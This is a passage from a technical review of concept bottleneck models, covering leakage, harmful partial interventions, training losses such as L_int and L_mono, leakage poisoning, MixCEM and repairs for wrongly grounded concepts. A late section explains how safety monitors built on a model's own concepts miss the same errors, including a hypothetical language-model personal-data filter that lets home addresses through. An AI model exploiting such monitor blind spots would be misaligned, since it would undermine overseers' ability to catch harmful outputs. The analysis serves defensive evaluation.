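Accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, although every displayed concept was already correct. No other task predictor would do better on the entered values, because images with different labels now have the same score.

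### Deleted information and unfamiliar combinations

In this model, the intervention deletes information. Only the difference between 0.1 and 0.3 carried information about the label, and the intervention replaces both values with 0, so retraining the task predictor cannot recover it.

An intervention can also cause harm when it leaves the hidden information intact. Suppose a driving model has a "red light" concept and one unnamed activation, and both switch on for any hazard. During training, the task predictor receives only "both off" and "both on". If a user switches off a false red light while a pedestrian is crossing, the predictor receives "red light off, activation on". Its training did not determine the output for that combination, so the car may not stop. The activation still indicates a hazard, so a predictor trained on such combinations could learn to stop.

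Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, point out that correcting one concept and leaving related ones as predicted can produce an unfamiliar combination of concept values, even when the concept set is complete.

On real data, the two causes are hard to tell apart. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* reports a test on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, with 143 concepts labelled by a vision-language model. Setting 50 randomly chosen concepts to their labelled values lowered the accuracy of the label-free CBM, which uses continuous scores, from 86.7% to 77.8%, but raised the accuracy of a CBM with hard values from 86.8% to 89.3%. The label-free CBM's accuracy may have fallen because the intervention removed leaked information from its scores, or because the replacement values were unlike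 any the task predictor had received in training.

### The argument for keeping some leakage

Most researchers who have written about leakage want to remove it. Havasi, Parisini, Almudévar and their colleagues argue that it makes interventions unpredictable, because a user who changes a score also changes whatever else the score encodes. Espinosa Zarlenga agrees that this can happen but not that it has to, and considers some leakage necessary because real concept sets are usually incomplete.

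Espinosa Zarlenga tested several existing designs on a version of the CUB bird dataset with only 22 of its 112 concepts. Some leaky models gained about as much from corrections as a CBM with independent training, which leaks very little. Others hardly improved. Concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a vector, gained about as much as that CBM if random concepts had been set to their true values during training, but hardly improved otherwise. With all 112 concepts, every leaky model tested improved when corrected, though some only slightly.

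From this, Espinosa Zarlenga develops the idea of benign leakage, which has two conditions. Both divide the model's internal values into a part that an intervention replaces and a part that it leaves alone. C̄ᵢ is the part that an intervention on concept *i* replaces, Rᵢ is the part belonging to that concept that stays, and R is everything that stays. X is the image, and the subscript −*i* means all concepts except *i*.

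- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The part that stays contains nearly everything that the image can add about the label once the true concepts are known.
- Localisation: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ). The part that an intervention replaces contributes about as much to predicting the label as the true concept does, given the other concepts.

The four-score model fails the sufficiency condition. An intervention replaces its only score and leaves no other activation in place, so I(Y; R | C) is 0 bits instead of the required 1. If a separate unnamed activation held the label information, the model would meet both conditions and interventions would do no harm. But the answer would then come entirely from that activation, so benign leakage does not make the displayed concepts an explanation of the answer.

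### Training on fully corrected concepts

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term called L_int to the training objective. It is the expected label loss after every concept has received its true value:

L_int = E[loss(*y*, *f*(*c*, *r*))].

Here *c* stands for the true concept values and *r* for the values that the intervention leaves alone. With the usual cross-entropy loss, and a task predictor flexible enough to learn the true probabilities, the lowest L_int possible for a given extractor is

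H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C).

Training cannot change H(Y | C), the uncertainty about the label given the true concepts, so it can lower the total only by raising I(Y; R | C), as sufficiency requires.

There is no such proof for localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga conjectures that localisation occurs because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions. If a concept's true value will appear in a known place, using it there is simpler than encoding the same information again elsewhere. In support of this, a network trained with L_int but without concept loss learned to track the 22 bird concepts in 22 chosen activations, with an average AUC of 0.81.

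The main experiment used a CBM with a residual channel of 500 unnamed activations alongside the 22 concepts. Trained with L_int, it classified 73.3% of the birds correctly, against 47.6% for the independently trained CBM. Its concept AUC was almost the same (93.65% against 93.90%). The residual model's label accuracy was also higher when averaged over the intervention curve.

Missing concepts account for only part of the difference in label accuracy. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* reports that a linear classifier given the true values of 22 concepts, chosen by the same kind of procedure, reached 84.9% accuracy. The missing concepts thus lowered accuracy by about 15 points, and most of the independent CBM's errors came from misrecognising the concepts it had. The residual channel may have helped largely by compensating for those recognition errors.

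Espinosa Zarlenga also compared how the two models use their concepts by counting, for each species, how many of the five inputs with the largest weights were the same in both task predictors. The average was 4.31 out of 5. Two independently trained CBMs that differed only in their random starting values shared an average of 4.45, while a model with the residual channel but no L_int shared 2.01 with the independent CBM.

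This is good evidence that L_int makes the predictor give the named concepts large weights, but weaker evidence that the concepts explain the answer. The comparison ignores the combined effect of 500 smaller weights. The unnamed activations also have no fixed range, so a small weight on a large activation can affect the answer more than a large weight on a concept score between 0 and 1.

L_int matters most when the residual channel is large. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, a model trained without L_int still responded to corrections when the channel had 20 unnamed activations, but with 500 its accuracy hardly changed however many concepts were corrected. With L_int, the model responded strongly at both sizes.

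### Why the two conditions do not rule out harm

Verghese and colleagues asked whether sufficiency and localisation guarantee that corrections are safe. They define the intervention harm of correcting a set of concepts *S* as

η(*S*) = risk(*S*) − risk(no concepts).

The risk is the expected label loss after the concepts in *S* receive their true values while the residual channel stays unchanged. The harm is partial if *S* omits at least one concept and full if *S* contains them all. In the driving model with merged hazards and the correct rule, correcting only "red light" raises the error rate by 8 percentage points, which is a partial harm, but correcting both concepts causes no harm.

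They prove that harm can be arbitrarily large even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency almost exactly. The proof uses a small example, restated here as a car repair bill. Suppose that a dented door adds 1 to the bill and a broken engine adds 10. Each fault occurs in half of the cars, independently of the other. Only the dent is a named concept, and the extractor gets it wrong for 1% of cars.

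The residual channel has a single activation, which is 1 if the predicted dent value differs from the true engine value and 0 if they match. The task predictor compares this activation with the predicted dent value to work out the state of the engine, and then adds up the bill. For a car with both faults whose dent the extractor has missed, this happens:

| | Dent value | Activation | Inferred engine | Bill | True bill |
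|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 0 | 1 | broken | 10 | 11 |
| After correction | 1 | 1 | fine | 1 | 11 |

The user's correction is accurate, but it makes the error ten times as large because the activation made sense only in combination with the wrong dent value, which the user has overwritten. Across all cars, the expected squared error rises from 0.01 to 1. If a broken engine cost 100 instead of 10, this error would rise to 100.

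Sufficiency nearly holds in this example. The residual channel lacks only about 0.08 of the one bit needed to determine the engine's state from the true dent value. Rarer extractor errors shrink this gap further, but raising the cost of an engine can still make the harm arbitrarily large.

The example has limits as a warning about real models. The share of wrong bills stays at 1%, so an accuracy test would show no harm. The theorem also covers approximate sufficiency, and in this example the gap closes completely only if the extractor makes no errors. Training with L_int would also discourage such a model, because an activation that recorded only the engine's state would reduce the post-correction loss to zero.

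The theorem shows that approximately meeting the two conditions does not guarantee safe interventions. Espinosa Zarlenga had already conceded part of this point, noting that no property of the concept values alone can ensure that a model responds well to corrections, because the response also depends on the task predictor.

### Harm from partial corrections

The experiments by Verghese and colleagues challenge L_int more directly. The ordinary label loss trains the model with no concepts corrected, and L_int trains it with all of them corrected. Neither covers partial corrections, even though a user is likely to correct only some of the concepts.

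They therefore add another term, L_mono, which penalises any single correction that makes the answer worse:

L_mono = E[max(0, loss after correcting *S* and *i* − loss after correcting *S*)].

Suppose the loss on an image is 0.50 after two corrections. If a third correction raises the loss to 0.58, the penalty is the increase, 0.08. If it lowers the loss to 0.40, the penalty is zero. If a model had zero penalty for every image at every step, true corrections could not raise its loss, whatever their order.

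Checking every step is impossible with many concepts, so for each batch of images, training checks five steps picked at random, from the first correction to the last. The penalty L_mono can change the residual channel and the task predictor but not the concept predictions. Without this restriction, training could reduce the penalty by making the concept predictions less accurate, and in tests on synthetic data the concept error did increase.

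The synthetic tests used five named concepts, few enough to check all 120 orders of correction, and between two and fifteen hidden ones. Without the two extra losses, L_int and L_mono, 84% of the orders passed through a state worse than no correction. L_int removed the full harm but not the partial harm. Adding L_mono reduced the largest partial harm by up to 99.7%. When the label depended more on the hidden concepts, full harm was larger and more orders were harmful.

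For the test on real images, Verghese and colleagues used the CUB attributes recorded for each photograph rather than the species-wide values. They made 80 sets of 50 concepts. For each set, they trained one model with neither extra loss, one with L_int, and one with both, all with a residual channel of 32 activations. They corrected each model's concepts in the same 512 random orders and measured the average log loss on the test images after each correction. The log loss depends on the probability the model gives to the correct species.

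With L_int alone, 91.2% of the orders passed through a harmful state. Adding L_mono reduced this to 51.4%. Label accuracy stayed at about 78% in all three versions.

These percentages overstate the problem, because a state counted as harmful if it raised the average loss by more than 0.00000001. The table below shows the sizes of the harms, which are more informative. The last column shows what the same change in loss would do to a 50% probability for the correct species.

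| Training | Measure | Change in log loss | Equivalent change from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither loss | Full harm | +0.0198 | to 49.0% |
| L_int | Full harm | −0.0019 | to 50.1% |
| L_int | Largest partial harm | +0.0054 | to 49.7% |
| L_int and L_mono | Largest partial harm | +0.0004 | to 49.98% |

On average, even the worst partial corrections found were barely worse than no correction, although an average can hide serious harm to a few images. With L_int (second row), correcting all 50 concepts hardly improved the predictions, so these models seem to have relied mainly on their residual channels.

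A task predictor that ignores its concepts completely incurs no L_mono penalty, because no correction can make its answers worse. An evaluator should therefore measure how much true corrections help as well as how much they harm, and should also check the accuracy of the concept predictions. Their mean squared error was 0.141 with neither loss, 0.156 with L_int and 0.146 with both, so the extra training made them slightly less accurate.

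L_mono also cannot repair every fault. In the four-score model, no task predictor can recover the label after the correction, so the model would need a residual channel to hold that information. In the merged driving model, once a user switches off the false red light, a lone pedestrian produces the same concept values as an empty road, and no predictor that receives only those values can distinguish the two.

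Verghese and colleagues acknowledge another limitation. They train on random orders of correction, while real users or software may choose concepts in a particular order. Some of the random combinations could not occur in reality, so the model trains partly on states that no user would create.

### Corrections that update related concepts

When a user corrects only some concepts, the result is a mixture of true and predicted values. Updating the remaining concepts after each correction can make the mixture more consistent. For instance, if a bird's main colour is yellow, its crown is more likely to be yellow too.

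Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, do this by learning how the concept scores vary together. Their model works with logits, which are probabilities converted to an unlimited scale, and describes them with a joint normal distribution. When a user corrects concept A, the expected logit of concept B changes by

change in B = (covariance of A and B / variance of A) × change in A.

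Suppose the ratio for "yellow overall" and "yellow crown" is 0.8. A correction that raises the first logit by 3 then raises the second by 2.4. If the "yellow crown" logit started at −1 (a probability of about 27%), it moves to 1.4 (about 80%). The task predictor receives only 0 or 1 for each concept, which limits leakage.

In *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Singhi, Kim and colleagues (2024) instead train a small network that takes all the concept values after each correction and outputs better estimates of the uncorrected ones. It never overwrites a value the user entered. Developers can add it to a finished model without retraining the rest.

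Both methods reduce the number of corrections needed. On the bird data, Singhi and colleagues reached 93.9% accuracy after correcting about 16 groups of concepts instead of about 24. On Animals with Attributes 2, they reached 98% after 12 corrections instead of 19.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* reports larger gains from a third method. The method sorts images into typical combinations of concepts, such as "black all over", and gives each combination a weight. When a user enters a concept's value, the model multiplies each weight by the probability of that value under its combination, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose "black all over" and "brown and streaked" start with equal weights, and a black crown and a black throat each have a probability of 90% under the first and 10% under the second. Entering "black crown" changes the weights to 90% and 10%, which raises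 the probability of a black throat from 50% to 82%. After five corrections on the bird data, this model reached 96.9%, compared with 87.5% for the method of Vandenhirtz and colleagues and 76.8% for a CBM with hard values and no updating.

The bird and animal datasets are unusually favourable to all three methods. Every image of a species has the same concept values, so a few true values can identify the species and therefore all its other values. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, Singhi and colleagues found only small gains. Accuracy stayed below 38% even with every concept corrected, because the concepts together did not contain enough information.

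Correcting one concept can also introduce errors in others. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* reports that on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the accuracy of the model by Vandenhirtz and colleagues fell after the first few concepts were corrected to their true values. The paper attributes this to large adjustments of very uncertain concepts, which can push related concepts the wrong way.

Wrong answers from the user are a greater danger. Updating lost its advantage on the bird data when 20% of the entered values were false. Average accuracy over the whole intervention curve was then 83.0% for the CBM without updating, 82.7% for the method of Vandenhirtz and colleagues and 82.3% for the latent-class model. The latent-class model's accuracy rose to 93.7% when the researchers gave it the user's error rate, which lets it discount an answer that conflicts with the others. In practice, someone would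 have to estimate that rate.

How users choose which concepts to correct also matters. Singhi and colleagues found that when corrections came in random order, a network trained on random orders worked better than one trained on corrections of the most uncertain concepts.

None of these methods updates a residual channel, which is the source of the error in the repair-bill example. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* extends the joint normal distribution to the unnamed activations, so correcting a concept also changes them. In bird classification with 22 concepts, its model was 68.2% accurate before any correction, compared with 49.0% for the version without a residual channel. Its accuracy exceeded 90% with all concepts corrected.

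The update works only if the model has learned a strong enough relationship between the concepts and the unnamed activations. In the repair-bill example, the activation matches the dent value when the engine is fine and is its opposite when the engine is broken. Across all cars, the two are uncorrelated, so an update that uses a single covariance for the whole dataset would leave the activation unchanged. A covariance predicted separately for each car could correct it, and the residual model predicts one for each image.

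### What the two sides now agree on

The two sides of the dispute now agree on more. Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote the paper by Verghese and colleagues with Christopher Banerji, who also worked on the leakage scores of Parisini and colleagues. Verghese and colleagues accept that models with incomplete concept sets need additional information to be accurate and that L_int makes full correction safer, but they show that L_int is not enough for partial corrections. Their test for benign leakage is whether the answer holds up at every step a user might take, which is stricter than the two original conditions.

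Researchers have not settled whether a leaky model's concepts explain its answers. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that critics rarely define interpretability in a testable way, and that a partial explanation from an accurate model is more useful than one from an inaccurate model. However, a leak-free model has the advantage that its concepts, even if the set is incomplete, fully account for its answers, including wrong ones, because nothing else affects those answers.

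## Relying on the concepts for new inputs, new rules and monitoring

Named concepts are appealing partly because people can reuse them. If a model recognises pedestrians and red lights correctly, developers can give it a new traffic rule about them without retraining it, and any correct rule will produce correct actions. If the concepts are wrongly grounded, a correct new rule may produce wrong actions, even though the error didn't affect the model's answers under the old rule.

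### An emergency vehicle

Marconato and colleagues imagine putting a car's trained concept extractor into an ambulance. In their survey's version of the example, an emergency vehicle may pass a red light during an emergency if no pedestrian is on the road, so pedestrians are the only thing it must stop for.

The table applies this rule to the 1,000 driving frames used earlier. Under the ordinary rule, the extractor with swapped hazards and the one with merged hazards both got every action right.

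| Scene | Frames | Correct action | Swapped concepts | Merged concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 600 | go | go | go |
| Red light only | 300 | go | stop (wrong) | go |
| Pedestrian only | 80 | stop | go (wrong) | go (wrong) |
| Both | 20 | stop | stop | go (wrong) |

The swapped model labels a lone pedestrian as a red light, which the ambulance may now ignore, so the ambulance drives on. The ambulance also stops at red lights when the crossing is empty, because the model labels the lights as pedestrians. The merged model never labels anything as a pedestrian, so the ambulance drives towards all of them. The merged model's accuracy is still 90%, compared with 62% for the swapped model, because scenes with pedestrians are rare.

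The ordinary driving task allowed 26 shortcuts. Under the emergency rule, 15 of them would make the ambulance drive on in at least one kind of scene with a pedestrian. Another eight would only make it stop needlessly at red lights. The remaining three always give the right action, but they get the red light wrong in some scenes with a pedestrian, so they could lead to wrong actions under another rule.

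Developers can check for this problem before anyone drives the ambulance. They take test images with concept labels, apply the new rule once to the true concepts and once to the reported ones, and compare the resulting actions for each kind of scene. They need no new images if the ambulance will encounter the same kinds of scenes as the car.

### Later tasks with new concepts

A wrong grounding can also spread to concepts that developers add later. Suppose they add "stop sign" to the driving model and train it on new images labelled only "stop" or "go". The merged extractor can turn on "red light" for stop signs too, never turn on "stop sign", and still predict every label correctly. The mistake causes errors only when a rule treats red lights and stop signs differently. If the car must wait at a red light until it turns green, but may leave a stop sign once the road is clear, the model will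 keep the car waiting at the stop sign indefinitely.

Correct old concepts would have helped here, because if "red light" and "pedestrian" both stay off at a lone stop sign, the model can predict "stop" only by switching on the new concept.

In *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*, Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues (2023) measured what happens when models learn several tasks in sequence. Such models tend to forget earlier tasks, so developers often use replay, which mixes stored examples from those tasks into later training. Ordinary replay rewards the model for still giving the old labels, even if its concepts have changed meaning.

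In one experiment, DeepProbLog, the rule-based predictor, first learned to add even digits from four sums (0 + 6, 4 + 6, 2 + 8 and 4 + 8). The models often learned a shortcut that these sums allow. A handwritten 4 resembles a 9, and if the model reads it as a 9, it can get all four sums right only by reading 0 as 5, 2 as 7, 6 as 1 and 8 as 3. The second task contained only odd digits, so the model could learn them correctly and still misread the even ones. The final test used new combinations, such as an even digit plus an odd one.

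| Training method | Examples with concept labels | Sums from the two tasks | Digits | New combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay (DER) | 10% | 77.5% | 49.5% | 6.8% |
| Replay (DER++) | 10% | 82.1% | 49.4% | 5.0% |
| Replay with stored concepts (COOL) | none | 38.8% | 24.1% | 4.9% |
| Replay with stored concepts (COOL) | 1% | 67.9% | 77.7% | 53.2% |
| Replay with stored concepts (COOL) | 10% | 70.7% | 80.2% | 57.1% |

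DER++ had the best accuracy on the sums it had trained on, but got only 5% of the new combinations right. About half of its digits were correct, as expected if it read the odd digits correctly and the even ones wrongly. With this shortcut, the model misreads every even digit by five, so it always gets the sum of an even and an odd digit wrong. It gets the sum of two even digits right only if the errors cancel, as when it reads 0 + 8 as 5 + 3. Multiplication would fail as well, since the model would calculate 4 × 6 as 9 × 1.

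COOL, the method Marconato and colleagues propose, also stores the model's earlier concept probabilities and penalises later changes to them. It worked well with concept labels for only about 30 examples per task. Without concept labels, it did no better than ordinary replay, because preserving concepts that were wrong from the start is of little use.

A second experiment used pictures of two objects, and the model had to decide whether they had the same colour or shape. Each of five tasks introduced two new colours and two new shapes. A model could solve all five with only two colour concepts, for instance by storing grey and green as one colour and red and blue as the other. Without concept labels, accuracy fell to about 25% on new pairings of objects from the training tasks, where the two objects always differed in both colour and shape. A model with two colour concepts and two shape concepts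 would be expected to score roughly this, since the objects in an unfamiliar pair would appear to differ in colour about half the time and in shape about half the time.

Good concepts are not enough for reuse if the task predictor is learned. In a third experiment, on a sequence of addition tasks without shortcuts, a CBM trained with COOL recognised 78% of the digits but got only 38% of the sums right. Marconato and colleagues attribute this mainly to forgetting in the task predictor. DeepProbLog, which had the rule for addition and so could not forget it, recognised 85% of the digits and got 72% of the sums right.

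### Leakage poisoning on unfamiliar images

New inputs can cause problems even when the rules stay the same. A person may still be able to read a noisy X-ray that the model misreads, so human corrections should be especially useful here. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) found in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* that these corrections often help much less than they should if the model relies on leaked information.

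When a user corrects every concept in an ordinary CBM that passes on probabilities, the task predictor no longer receives any information from the image, so noise in the image cannot affect the answer. A concept embedding model uses the image to compute two vectors for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent". A correction selects the right vector, but that vector still contains other information from the image. If the image is noisy, this information may be unlike anything the task predictor received in training. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call the resulting damage leakage poisoning.

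A residual channel has the same weakness. Keeping its extra information out of reach of corrections can prevent interventions from doing harm on familiar images, but corrections then cannot repair that information when the image corrupts it.

To test this, the researchers trained models on clean images and then made as many as 10% of the colour values in the test images fully dark or fully bright. They used the dataset's labels to correct randomly chosen concepts until every concept had its true value. The table shows label accuracy at that point for animals with the full set of 85 concepts and for birds with about a quarter of the usual concepts. The last row is an estimate of the best accuracy possible from the true concepts alone.

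| Model | Animals, clean | Animals, noisy | Birds, clean | Birds, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM with probabilities | 99.5% | 99.5% | 79.6% | 79.6% |
| CBM with a residual channel | 99.5% | 99.3% | 87.5% | 24.3% |
| Concept embedding model | 98.9% | 44.8% | 92.1% | 44.6% |
| MixCEM | 100% | 100% | 96.6% | 90.4% |
| True concepts alone | 100% | 100% | 87.6% | 87.6% |

On clean bird images, the concept embedding model beat the ordinary CBM by more than 12 points, thanks to information that its concepts lacked. On noisy images, it was 35 points worse with the same corrections. The animal results show that this can happen even when the concept set is complete and the model doesn't need leaked information.

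The damage depended on the dataset as well as the design, so developers can't predict it from the type of model alone. The residual model failed badly on the birds but not on the animals. With all 112 bird concepts, the concept embedding model still reached 96.1% on noisy images.

Developers can check whether the task predictor receives only the corrected concept values by comparing its accuracy on clean and noisy images after full correction. If it does, its accuracy must be the same on both, so any gap shows that it also receives something else from the image. Developers can run this test before deployment by adding noise or blur to images that already have concept labels.

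### How MixCEM limits the damage

MixCEM, the design that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose, splits each concept vector into two parts. One is a fixed vector for "present" or "absent", which is the same for every image. The other is a residual, computed from the image, which can supply information that the concepts lack. The model adds them together after shrinking the residual according to how uncertain it is about the concept:

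concept vector = fixed vector + (1 − *H*(*p*)) × residual.

Here *p* is the predicted probability of the concept and *H*(*p*) is its entropy in bits, which is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when *p* is 0.5. The model keeps about 92% of the residual when *p* is 0.99, but only about 3% when *p* is 0.6. The idea is that noise makes the model less certain of its concepts, so it relies less on the residual, which noise can corrupt.

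Training adds a loss for predicting the label from the true concepts and the fixed vectors alone, so the task predictor learns to work without the residuals. It also removes residuals at random. After training, a calibration step adjusts the concept probabilities to better match the model's accuracy, because an overconfident model would keep too much of its residuals.

MixCEM also responded better to corrections than the concept embedding model did on blurred, shrunken and rotated images. In another test, models trained on handwritten digits were given photographs of house numbers. After full correction, MixCEM's AUC for the label was about 31 points higher than the concept embedding model's, but only about 3 points higher than a probabilistic CBM's.

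The design makes a person's help more effective, but it does not make the model safe to use alone. On the noisy birds, the model's accuracy before any correction was only 11.6%. On noisy CIFAR-10 images, with concept labels from a vision-language model, it did worse than a predictor given only the corrected concepts, at every level of correction reported. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues add that a person cannot correct a concept if the image is too degraded for them to recognise it.

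MixCEM also depends on the model being uncertain about unfamiliar images. This held in the bird data that the researchers examined, but a model can be wrong with high confidence. The merged driving model may classify a pedestrian as a red light with high confidence, and MixCEM would then keep almost all of the residual. MixCEM is designed to handle corrupted extra information and does not correct a wrong grounding.

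In the later defence of leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga calls the safety arguments against it legitimate and does not try to disprove them. One of these arguments is that leakage makes interventions less effective under such shifts. The case for benign leakage is therefore strongest where new inputs resemble the training data.

### A proof about the concept and a failure on the street

Some verification tools can prove that a model obeys a rule stated in terms of its concepts. Marconato and colleagues warn that wrong grounding undermines such proofs, and give the example of checking whether a car always stops for pedestrians. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but the emergency vehicle example shows why it is right.

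Its task predictor outputs "stop" whenever "pedestrian" is on. Checking both possible values of "red light" proves this for every image the camera could record, but the proof does not cover what switches "pedestrian" on. In the merged model, nothing does, so the vehicle still drives towards all 100 pedestrians in the table even though the statement "whenever the concept is on, the vehicle stops" is true.

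To reach a conclusion about the street, one needs a second statement, that the concept is on whenever a pedestrian is there. Together, the two give

probability of not stopping for a pedestrian ≤ 1 − recall of "pedestrian".

The proof links the concept to the action, but recall has to be measured on labelled images. The guarantee is therefore statistical, and recall measured in daylight would not support a claim about driving at night.

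A monitor that reads the model's own concepts misses the same errors. Suppose it raises an alarm whenever "pedestrian" is on and the vehicle keeps going. The rule already prevents that combination, so the alarm never sounds, even when real pedestrians are in the way. A separate pedestrian detector could catch the error because it does not depend on the faulty concept.

The second detector must also make different mistakes. If each detector misses 5% of pedestrians and the misses are independent, both miss only 0.25% of pedestrians. If they miss the same people, for example because both were trained on the same faulty labels, adding the second detector leaves the miss rate at 5%.

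The same reasoning would apply if an overseer relied on a language model's layer of named concepts. Suppose a filter blocks every reply for which the concept "reveals personal data" is on. If the concept responds to phone numbers but not to home addresses, the filter will let the addresses through even though it follows its rule correctly. The overseer could not detect this from the concept scores alone and would need replies that people had checked for personal data.

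### Checks before a new use

Before relying on a model's concepts in a new setting, developers should do three things:

1. Collect inputs from that setting and have people label the concepts by examining each input. Compare these labels with the reported concepts, then apply the new rules to both and count the actions that differ.
2. Repeat the interventions on those inputs, up to correcting every concept. Compare the results with those on familiar inputs and with a predictor that receives only the corrected concepts. If the model does worse than that predictor, something outside the corrected concepts may be damaging its answers.
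3. Give any safety monitor its own detector, with separately collected labels and preferably a different sensor. Measure how often it misses the same cases as the model, since its own accuracy does not reveal this.

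## Choosing a repair

The right repair depends on which fault the checks found. Training should include more information about what a concept's name means if the concept is wrongly grounded, and should limit how much information its score can carry if the score leaks. A repair for one fault may do nothing for the other. For example, rounding every score to 0 or 1 limits leakage, but a model with swapped hazards will still report pedestrians as red lights.

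### How many concept labels, and which

The most direct repair for wrong grounding is to label some of the concepts and penalise the model for getting them wrong. In their short 2023 paper, Marconato and colleagues calculated how many shortcuts this leaves. Suppose a task label follows from *n* concept combinations, and people have labelled all the concepts in *m* of them. That label then contributes a factor of *n*ⁿ⁻ᵐ to the number of remappings that fit, instead of *n*ⁿ. If the model must also be able to reconstruct the input from its concepts, the factor is (*n* − *m*)!. For the driving task with two hazards, this gives:

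| Scenes with concept labels | Shortcuts left | Shortcuts left with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 5 |
| Pedestrian only | 8 | 1 |
| Pedestrian only, red light only | 2 | 0 |
| All scenes with a hazard | 0 | 0 |

Unless the extractor is restricted further, ruling out every shortcut can require labels for nearly every combination of concept values. That is impossible for the full driving task, whose 21 concepts have about two million combinations. Separate detectors reduce the number of labels needed, because what a detector learns about a pedestrian in one scene carries over to others.

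Which concepts people label can matter more than how many shortcuts remain. Labelling both concepts, but only in scenes with a single hazard, leaves two shortcuts. With one of them, the model outputs "red light only" when both hazards are present, so an ambulance that is allowed to pass red lights would drive towards the pedestrian. Labelling only "pedestrian", but in every kind of scene, leaves only the three shortcuts that are harmless under the ambulance's rule. In their survey, Marconato and colleagues also recommend labelling the concepts that matter most for later use.

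Concept labels were the most effective repair in the 2023 experiments on real driving images, although they slightly lowered action F1 and failed for left turns. According to Marconato and colleagues, the annotations for many images marked the concepts needed for a left turn as absent, so the model learned to predict that they were absent.

### Extra tasks and stricter rules

Training on a second task with the same concepts can rule out groundings that fit only the first. Take the model that learned addition from 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, which allowed 59 shortcuts. The survey considers two additional labels, the product of the digits and whether the first digit is larger:

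| Labels for each pair | Readings that fit 4 and 5 | Readings that fit 3 and 2 | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10 | 6 | 59 |
| Sum and comparison | 5 | 3 | 14 |
| Sum and product | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The sum and product together don't determine the order of the digits, so a model could still read the 4 as a 5 and the 5 as a 4. Adding the comparison removes this ambiguity. The survey incorrectly states that the sum and product alone leave only the correct reading.

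In the 2023 experiments, adding multiplication greatly improved the learned concepts. Marconato and colleagues trained three rule-based methods on three pairs of digits: DeepProbLog, Logic Tensor Networks, and the semantic loss, which penalises a network for giving a low probability to outputs that satisfy the rules. Across the three methods, concept F1 was about 0 with sums alone, 38 to 78 with products alone, and at least 98 with both.

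Adding a second task requires a new set of labels, and a suitable task may not exist. For the driving model, the correct action for an ambulance would work as the second label, but providing it amounts to labelling pedestrians.

Developers can also add rules without collecting labels. The survey suggests a rule that red and green lights cannot be on together. A model that reports a pedestrian as a red light would then break the rule whenever someone crosses in front of a green light, unless the model also gets the green light wrong. The rule helps only if the training data contain such scenes, and the survey lists no benchmark results for it. Developers can't add rules to some tasks, such as addition, where the rule is already complete and changing it would change the task.

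### Repairs without extra labels

Reconstruction, entropy terms and separate processing need no new labels, but each rules out only some shortcuts.

Reconstruction rules out merged concepts but not swapped ones. It also requires training a second network to rebuild the image, which is hard on street scenes because the network has to reproduce the background as well as the pedestrian.

An entropy term rewards the model for using all its concept values across a batch of images. This discourages an extractor from always leaving "pedestrian" off, but an extractor that swaps two equally common concepts scores as well as a correct one. The term can also favor an inaccurate detector over a perfect one. If pedestrians appear in 2% of frames, a perfect detector has an entropy of 0.14 bits, while one that fires on half the frames has the maximum of 1 bit.

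Contrastive learning is an alternative to reconstruction that takes less compute. It trains the model to give the same concepts to altered copies of an image and different concepts to different images. The survey warns that an alteration such as rotation can change what a digit looks like, and that there is no proof that the method reduces shortcuts.

Separate processing runs the extractor on each object separately. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues tested it on the three-bit task and on digit addition, with every combination in the training data. They kept 30 nearly optimal models for each method. None of the models trained with separate processing had learned a shortcut, compared with 83% to 100% of those trained without it.

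This success depended on the task. If one detector reads three bits and gets all of them backwards, the answer to "is the number of ones odd?" changes and no longer matches the label. With two bits, the answer stays the same, so the error goes unnoticed. Separate processing also requires someone to find the objects first. *Neurosymbolic Object-Centric Learning with Distant Supervision* (2025) addresses this by using labels for the whole scene to learn the objects that the rules refer to.

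### Why the early repairs worked only in combination

Marconato and colleagues showed that separate processing was not enough when training combinations were missing. Their digit-addition task used only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. All the models processed the digits separately. The table shows concept F1 on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged over ten runs. "Labels" means concept labels for the digits 4 and 9.

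| Added repair | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Entropy | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Reconstruction and labels | 1.9 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Entropy and labels | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

No repair worked on its own for any of the methods. Combining labels and entropy worked well for two of them, but the semantic loss never scored above 62. Marconato and colleagues suggest that its extra neural layer, which predicts the final label, gives it too much freedom.

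A repair can also interfere with the main task. The label F1 of Logic Tensor Networks fell from 98.1 to 76.3 with reconstruction and to 81.9 with the entropy term. Some repairs conflict with each other. For example, smoothing keeps the model from becoming certain about any concept, so it works against concept labels and reconstruction, which reward definite concept values.

The count of shortcuts cannot predict all of this, because it applies only to models that fit the training labels perfectly. DeepProbLog with concept labels had a label F1 of only 84.9, so it did not meet that condition. A repair can therefore rule out a shortcut in theory while training still gets stuck on poor concepts.

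### One labelled example per concept

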